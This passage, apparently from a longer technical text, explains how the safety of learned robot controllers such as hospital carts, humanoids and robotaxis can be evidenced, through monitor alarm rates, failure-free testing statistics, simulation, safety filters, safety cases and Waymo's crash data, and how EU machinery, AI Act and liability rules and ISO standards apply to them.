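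An early alarm isn't always a useful warning. In the simulated tests of the internal monitors, one type raised the alarm sooner than another on two sets of tasks, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the simulator recorded any failure. Some of these alarms may have detected the coming failure, while others may have been raised by chance on runs that later failed for a different reason.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a fairly good monitor. Suppose a hospital group's carts make 1,000 trips a day, one of which goes wrong, and the monitor catches every failure but raises a false alarm on 13% of the other trips. Staff then get about 130 false alarms and one real one each day, and they will soon stop responding quickly to alarms.

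### After the alarm

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the machine responds to them. If the cart slows from 2 m/s to 1.08 m/s for the next 10 m, each alarm delays it by about four seconds, and 130 alarms a day delay the whole fleet by a total of nine minutes. If the cart stops and waits five minutes for a porter, the total delay is almost 11 hours a day.

Wang and colleagues point out that, besides an alarm, the machine needs a backup controller and a rule for when to switch to it. The backup must respond faster than the hazard develops. On a soapy floor, a cart that brakes as soon as its wheels slip at 2 m/s needs nearly a second and 1.4 m to slow to 1.08 m/s, so the alarm comes too late for anyone who steps out within that distance.

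A safety manoeuvre needs more planning when the machine can't simply stop. Agility Robotics makes a humanoid that kneels when a person approaches. This trigger is sensible because the robot starts to kneel while it can still balance.

Kneeling also makes a later fall less dangerous. If a 60 kg humanoid lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m above the floor, the energy a fall can release drops from about 530 to 290 joules. But the robot has to finish kneeling before a person is close enough for it to fall on them, which for a humanoid 1.7 m tall is roughly 1.7 m. If kneeling takes two seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s comes 2.8 m closer in that time, so it should start kneeling when they are at least 4.5 m away.

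In a warehouse with few people, such a robot might rarely have to kneel. In a hospital corridor, if somebody passes every 30 seconds and the robot takes 15 seconds to kneel, wait and stand up again, it would spend half its time doing this. The hospital would then be under pressure to shorten the detection distance, which would leave the robot less time to kneel.

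## What evidence could show that a product is safe enough

Before a hospital lets a robotic cart or humanoid robot into its corridors, it will want to know how often the machine injures people. The maker can run the machines for a long time and count the injuries, but a safe product will cause very few.

### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose that serious failures happen at random, at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

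e^(−λn).

This drops to 5% when λn is about 3. A maker that has seen no failures in n hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3/n.

If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in twenty.

To show that a machine has fewer than one serious failure per million hours, the maker needs 3 million hours without one. Boston Dynamics' test fleet, which walks about 2,000 hours a week, would take 29 years to reach that total. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 45 years.

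Even one failure per million hours may be too many. If the 50,000 robots that Hyundai has committed to deploying each worked ten hours a day, together they would reach a million hours every two days.

Many hours of testing also provide little evidence about danger if dangerous situations rarely occur in them. Suppose a hospital group accepts at most one collision per 10,000 cart trips. By the same rule, it needs 30,000 trips without a collision, which takes a month at 1,000 trips a day. But if somebody steps out 0.6 m ahead of the cart on one trip in 1,000, only about 30 of those trips test whether it stops in time, and the others show only that it can drive down a corridor with nobody in the way.

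### When the bound lapses

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Suppose the cart drives at 2 m/s, which lets it stop in time on a dry floor but not on a soapy one. In the first hospital, the floor is soapy on one trip in 1,000 and somebody steps out on one trip in 1,000. If the two are independent, the cart hits somebody once in a million trips, so it has a 97% chance of completing a 30,000-trip test without hitting anyone. The maker then sells it to a second hospital, where the floor is soapy on one trip in ten and somebody steps out on one trip in twenty. There it hits somebody once in 200 trips, which is 50 times the limit of one in 10,000 that the test supported.

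The policy is the same in both hospitals and responds to each situation as it did before. Distribution shift is therefore a problem for evidence as well as for control. Human drivers' crash rates also vary by place. Waymo estimates that, where its robotaxis operate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The old bound also no longer applies after a software update. If Boston Dynamics released a new walking policy every month, each version would get about 8,700 hours of testing, and a month without a serious failure would show only that such failures happen less than once in 2,900 hours. After 29 years, the company would have its 3 million hours, but they would be spread across versions tested for about 8,700 hours each.

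Showing that an update has not made a product worse takes even longer. Suppose the old version fails once per million hours and the new one fails twice as often. To have an 84% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the maker needs to test the new version for about 10 million hours, during which it would fail about 20 times.

Evidence from the old version can still be useful, though. Engineers can run both versions through the same simulated situations and study the ones where they behave differently. If the new version of the cart behaves differently only near the lifts, the old results still apply in the corridors. But retraining a neural network tends to change its outputs slightly in almost every situation, so someone has to judge which differences matter.

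### Getting by with fewer hours

A maker can gather evidence in fewer trials by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose a dummy steps out in front of a hospital cart 3,000 times in a test corridor, and the cart always stops. The cart then probably fails in fewer than one such case in 1,000. If people step out on one trip in 1,000, it would hit somebody on fewer than one trip in a million. Showing this from ordinary use would take about 3 million trips without a collision. The result applies only if the test corridor is like the hospital, because a cart that fails only on soapy floors would pass every test on a dry one.

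#### Simulation

Hours accumulate much faster in simulation. A computer that simulates 4,000 carts at once in real time completes 3 million hours in about a month. But if real driving is the only evidence, the maker still needs 3 million hours of it to show that hazards missing from the simulator cause fewer than one failure per million hours.

Checking the simulator's parts is usually easier. Engineers could measure friction at 3,000 random places and times in the hospital. If no reading is below 0.4, they can be fairly confident that the floor is more slippery than that at fewer than one in 1,000 places and times. The times need to be random so that the sample includes floors that are soapy from cleaning.

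Real accidents can also supply test cases for rare events that ordinary testing seldom includes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, these are accidents that human drivers had, and a robotaxi may have different ones, such as driving at speed into a closed construction zone.

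#### Searching for rare failures

*Importance sampling* makes rare events common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. In the first hospital, soapy floors and people stepping out each affect one trip in 1,000. Suppose the simulator raises both to one trip in two. Each simulated collision then counts as

(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 1/250,000

of a collision. In 1,000 simulated trips, about 250 end in a collision, so the estimated rate is 250/250,000 per 1,000 trips, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about a million trips to produce a single collision.

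The correction is accurate only if the probabilities used in it are accurate. If the hospital's floors are actually soapy on one trip in 100, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but engineers can correct it without rerunning the simulation.

An adversarial search, like the one that toppled ANYmal, can expose weaknesses that random trials miss. But it doesn't produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the harmful sequences it finds would occur in use.

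#### Proving things about the filter

Engineers can also prove that a safety filter prevents certain collisions. Suppose the filter limits the cart's speed v so that

vτ + v²/(2μg) + e ≤ d,

where d is the measured distance to the nearest person, τ is the delay before braking, and e is the most by which the sensor can overestimate the distance. With a delay of 0.1 s, friction of 0.4 and a sensor error of up to 0.3 m, the cart may drive at 1.98 m/s when the person appears to be 1 m away.

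Anyone can check that a cart obeying this rule stops before it reaches a person who is standing still. The proof holds for every policy, so it survives an update that changes only the policy. The remaining risk is that an assumption fails, and

chance of a collision ≤ chance of low friction + chance of a longer delay + chance of a larger sensor error + chance that the person moves towards the cart.

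Engineers can measure each of these separately, which is far quicker than waiting for collisions. The last one is the weak point because people in corridors usually walk, so the filter would need a further allowance for their speed.

A walking humanoid can't simply brake, so somebody would have to prove that it can always reach a safe position from any state the policy puts it in. That proof requires a reliable model of the robot's balance.

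#### Releasing in stages

A maker can also collect evidence in use, and limit the damage by using an update on only some trips at first. Suppose an update makes the cart hit somebody once in 500 trips on average. If all 1,000 daily trips use it, there are about two collisions a day. If only 100 do, there is about one every five days, and the maker can withdraw the update after the first collision.

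A small first stage has the disadvantage of producing evidence slowly. If a tenth of the trips run for a month without a collision, those 3,000 trips show only that collisions happen less than once in 1,000 trips, so a full release could still cause almost one a day. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the first stage would have to last 300 days, and by then the maker will probably want to release something newer. The hospitals in the first stage may also have drier floors than the rest, so the limit may not hold elsewhere.

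### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough alone, so makers of dangerous systems often combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how it determines that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. It breaks down possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and assesses the evidence before release. It also evaluates every new combination of software and hardware against such criteria.

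Part of a safety case for the cart might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter's speed limit lets the cart stop in time | The proof above, and braking tests | Worn brakes |
| The floors have friction of at least 0.4 | 3,000 random measurements | A new cleaning product |
| The sensor reads at most 0.3 m too far | Tests with dirt and reflections | A new sensor model |
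| The policy cannot bypass the filter | Inspection of the code | A change to the software that connects them |

The right-hand column makes this useful for a learned controller. If the hospital changes its cleaning product, the column shows engineers which measurements to repeat, which they couldn't learn from a single figure for clean hours. It also shows that most of the evidence remains valid under a new policy.

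A safety case, like a cost function, covers only the hazards that someone thought of. The maker also benefits if the case concludes that the product is safe, so an outside reviewer who looks for missing claims is more useful than one who checks only the claims in the table.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest body of real-world evidence about machines that move among the public comes from driverless cars. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

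| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The exact percentage reduction is uncertain with so few crashes, but even eight would have been 86% fewer than the human figure. The counts include crashes that were not the robotaxi's fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, for which the reduction was only 48%.

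The comparison depends on several choices, most of which seem reasonable. Police records miss some human crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury comparison has no such correction. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, but in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, they had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are a lower standard than the record of careful drivers alone.

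This is strong evidence that the cars have reduced injuries on the streets where they drive, but much weaker evidence about other conditions. The cities get hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it doesn't cover the fault behind Waymo's June 2026 recall, which let cars into closed freeway construction zones. It also doesn't count robotaxis that block a road without any contact.

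The crash data combine all software versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. A new version could therefore be worse than average for some time before the totals showed it. Waymo relies on its safety framework to catch such a version before release, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that the framework works.

Even 271 million miles are too few to estimate the rate of fatal crashes well, and Waymo doesn't report a separate comparison for them. If there had been no fatal crashes over that distance, the 3/n rule would show only that they happen less than once in 90 million miles.

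Waymo's figures cover the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars. They are not evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, which a driverless car need not use. The same method could be applied to robots, but it will be hard to copy. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's total mileage represents about 13.6 million hours of driving, which Spot's test fleet would take 130 years to match. A hospital would also need to know how often porters bump into people with their carts, and it has no police reports from which to count those collisions.

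### What the rules require in December 2026

#### Machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers robots in general but excludes motor vehicles covered by separate EU vehicle rules. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must be involved for a short list of products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If such a system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system.

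Two conditions keep the list short. First, the component must have a safety function, meaning it serves to eliminate or reduce a risk. A learned filter that stops the cart has one, but the policy that delivers the parcels probably does not. Second, the component must be "self-evolving", a term that is not among the regulation's definitions.

On a narrow reading, a frozen network does not evolve. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours a broader reading, under which a pre-trained model may count if it adapts during operation. Intertek is a certification company, so it would gain from the broader reading. The difference matters because most deployed models have fixed parameters (Intertek, 2025). A frozen filter that estimates friction and adjusts the cart's speed limit would need an outside assessment only on the broader reading.

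Other requirements apply whoever does the assessment:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
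- The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The machine must keep a record of its safety software versions for five years. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must also record data on their decisions, which the maker keeps for one year.

The regulation is still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. Another amendment, on digital documents and common specifications, had been provisionally agreed by May, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026). IBF Solutions reports that the Commission's guide to the regulation exists only as draft chapters, which may still change.

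#### The AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including rules on robustness, human oversight and monitoring after sale. These were due to apply to AI in regulated products by August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Digital Omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. As a result, for up to 18 months from January 2027, new robots will have to meet the new machinery rules but not these AI requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

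The European Union's new text leaves some doubt about which policies will come under them. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people. The cart's driving policy seems to meet the second condition. But according to the text's introduction, systems that serve only purposes such as automation or performance have no safety function, and the change is meant to narrow the category.

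#### Liability

The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an accident. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Software now counts as a product, so AI developers can face strict liability as manufacturers do, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

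Proving that a neural network is defective could still be very hard. The directive therefore allows courts to presume some facts unless the maker disproves them. The law firm Reed Smith expects this to lower the barriers for claimants. One such presumption applies when a company fails to disclose evidence after a court orders it to. That presumption could have helped a family like the one in Xiangyang, who asked for the robot's logs for more than nine months. The records kept under the Machinery Regulation would not have helped, because they are only for the authorities.

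#### ISO standards

The ISO standards are voluntary, but they give makers a recognized way to show that they have dealt with known hazards. So far, they fit the new robots poorly. When BSI, the British standards body, made the case for a new standard, it noted that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, which covers robots such as those for personal care, does not address industrial settings. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance.

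The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, on legs or on wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. According to ISO, it will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and not to robots whose speed and direction a person entirely controls. A companion standard for mobile robots that don't need to balance was at an earlier stage, as a working draft (ISO).

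### Do these rules fit learned controllers?

The argument that they do is that the Machinery Regulation mostly specifies results and leaves the method to the maker. A cart with an unpredictable policy and a reliable filter can comply, because the filter keeps the policy's errors from becoming hazards. Under the ban on dangerous changes that a machine makes to itself, a cart would be allowed to slow itself down on a slippery floor but not to raise its own tested speed limit.

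Some of the wording also suits machines that have to balance. An emergency stop must work "without creating additional risks" and may trigger a protective movement, so a humanoid could kneel before its motors switch off. A machine may also stop with its motors powered if it monitors the stop.

Other requirements are harder for a humanoid to meet. Machines must be stable enough not to fall during any action, and a power failure must not create a hazard, but a standing humanoid falls over when it loses power. A maker who cannot fully meet a requirement with current technology need only come as close to it as possible. The regulation does not specify how close is enough.

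More generally, the regulation requires that logic errors never lead to hazards, but testing a learned policy can only show that the rate of hazards is below some limit. The regulation doesn't give an acceptable rate or a number of test hours. Engineers usually get such figures from technical standards, but the standards for AI are late. Until they arrive, two makers could sell similar robots after very different amounts of testing.

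Updates are another weak point. The regulation counts a later change as a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it requires new protective measures. An update planned from the start that raises the cart's speed from 2.0 to 2.4 m/s would not qualify. The manufacturer's general duties still apply, but the definition does not require a new assessment, even though the statistical evidence for the old version does not cover the updated cart.

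The outside assessment is also aimed at an unusual product, a safety component that keeps learning. Very few makers will sell one, partly to avoid the assessment. The more common product is a frozen policy that keeps a heavy robot upright among people. Its maker can assess the robot without an outside body unless the authorities accept both the broad reading of "self-evolving" and the argument that balance is a safety function because it prevents falls.

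The rules are weakest where untrained people encounter the robots. The draft standard for balancing robots covers only industrial settings, while much of the recent growth in humanoids has come from shops and theme parks. The Machinery Regulation exempts "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks", but this probably means rides, so the regulation may well cover a general-purpose humanoid that a park buys. The European Union also lets exhibitors demonstrate machines that don't yet comply, if a sign says so and they take adequate measures to protect people, but exhibitors must work out for themselves which measures are adequate around a humanoid that kicks.
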